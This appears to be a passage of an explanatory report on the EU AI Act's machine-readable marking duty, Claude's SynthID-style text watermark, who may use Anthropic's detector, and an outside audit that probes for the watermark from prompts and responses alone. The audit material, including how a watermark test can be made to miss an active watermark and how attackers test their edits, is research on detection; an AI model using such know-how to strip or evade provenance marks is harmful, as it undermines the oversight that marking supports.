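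European law has largely removed that reason to hold back. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. This duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market before then had until 2 December 2026. Both dates appear in the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* and in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a summary of the July amendments to the Act by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

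The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June 2026, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the duty binds everyone the Act covers. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate, so signatories can rely on its measures. A company that doesn't sign has to show national authorities that its own method is good enough. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", which allows for the fact that paraphrase and translation weaken text watermarks.

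The European Commission's list of 18 November 2026 has 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A signature commits a company to marking its output but does not show which method it uses for text. Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI both use SynthID for images. The evidence for OpenAI's text is weaker. Aaronson wrote in August that the company "suggests that it plans to follow suit".

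### Claude's watermark

Anthropic first disclosed its plans to watermark Claude's output in a help article, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) covered on 11 August. On 14 August, Anthropic published a longer explanation, in which it described Claude's watermark as a version of SynthID-Text and traced the family of methods to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Anthropic has not published the settings, such as the context length, number of rounds or treatment of repeated contexts, so the detection rates in *Nature* may not apply to Claude.

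The watermark doesn't identify the user or the conversation. Anthropic applies it worldwide because the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit its use by region. A translation by Claude carries the watermark, since Claude chooses every word, but a light proofread may leave too few of Claude's word choices for the watermark to be detected.

Claude models released since 2 August 2026 have had the watermark from the start, and Anthropic added it to older ones during the transition period. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. These models' text is watermarked in Anthropic's own apps and programming interface, and also for most users who access the models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

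Six of the older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) come with a warning that their output may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature, top-k or top-p. Top-k keeps only the $k$ likeliest tokens, and top-p keeps the likeliest tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. According to Dathathri and colleagues, the method works with any such settings that leave the model a choice of tokens, so the limitation probably comes from how Anthropic added the watermark to these models.

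### Who may use the detectors

In August 2026, Aaronson complained that Google had restricted access to its text detector so heavily that colleagues who suspected students of cheating could make little use of it. He expected Anthropic to let anyone check for Claude's watermark.

Anthropic has not gone that far. In early December 2026 its detector was in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups could apply for access, as could some companies that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the Act. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. A university may therefore qualify, but a student contesting an accusation has no public tool for testing the essay.

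The Code seems to allow this. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* says providers must offer detection to users, researchers and others, usually for free, although smaller providers may charge a fee if the service is expensive to run. But another law firm, PLMJ, reports that the Code reserves less reliable methods for specialists and names watermark detection in free-form text as an example. The restriction lowers the risk that untrained people will treat a match as proof, and it makes it harder for attackers to test their edits.

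### An audit of Claude without the key

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested whether Claude carries a watermark without access to a detector, using only prompts and responses. The audit began with a published test by other researchers, who had used it to detect SynthID-Text in models they had watermarked themselves.

On Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, the test detected no watermark in any of ten configurations, though one was uninformative because the model's choices varied too little. Experiments on a small open model showed one possible reason: after a one-line change to how the software masks repeated contexts, the watermark was still active but the test could no longer detect it. It is not known whether Claude's software works this way.

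Desyatirikov then designed a test of how much a model's preference for one word changed with the context. In September 2026 the preference varied by 57 percentage points on Fable 5.1, but by 7 on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Sonnet 5, which did not yet have a watermark. The main statistic was significant only on Fable 5.1.

The official result was nevertheless inconclusive. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were concentrated in certain contexts, which could have created a false pattern. Desyatirikov had decided in advance that such refusals would prevent a positive finding. An open model without a watermark later varied by 59 points under the same test, so a large shift is not enough to establish a watermark.

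By November, Anthropic listed both comparison models as watermarked, which allowed a better test of the same models before and after.

| Model | Month (2026) | Watermarked, according to Anthropic | Variation in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 57 |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 12 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 47 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 13 |
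| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 48 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 39 |

Sonnet 5 is the most persuasive case. It received identical prompts both times and refused none of them in November, yet its preferences changed to almost the same pattern as Fable's. A shared key would explain this well, but a natural preference of Fable's would not. However, Sonnet 5's main statistic fell between the planned limits for a positive and a negative result. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear change after Anthropic listed it as watermarked, which remains unexplained. Anthropic's warning about the older models doesn't account for this, because Desyatirikov used the default settings.

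Christ and colleagues' definition of undetectability covers every efficient test. The ten negative results are not evidence that Claude's watermark meets this definition, because a single test can fail for reasons unrelated to the watermark's strength. Standard SynthID-Text doesn't meet it, because under one key a given context favours the same words in every answer.

Desyatirikov thinks the most plausible explanation is that the new test detected the watermark. If it did, Claude's version has the same weakness. Anthropic's statement that readers can't see the difference could still be true, because the test on Fable used almost 5,000 responses to specially designed prompts. An outsider would still need the key to determine whether a particular essay came from Claude.
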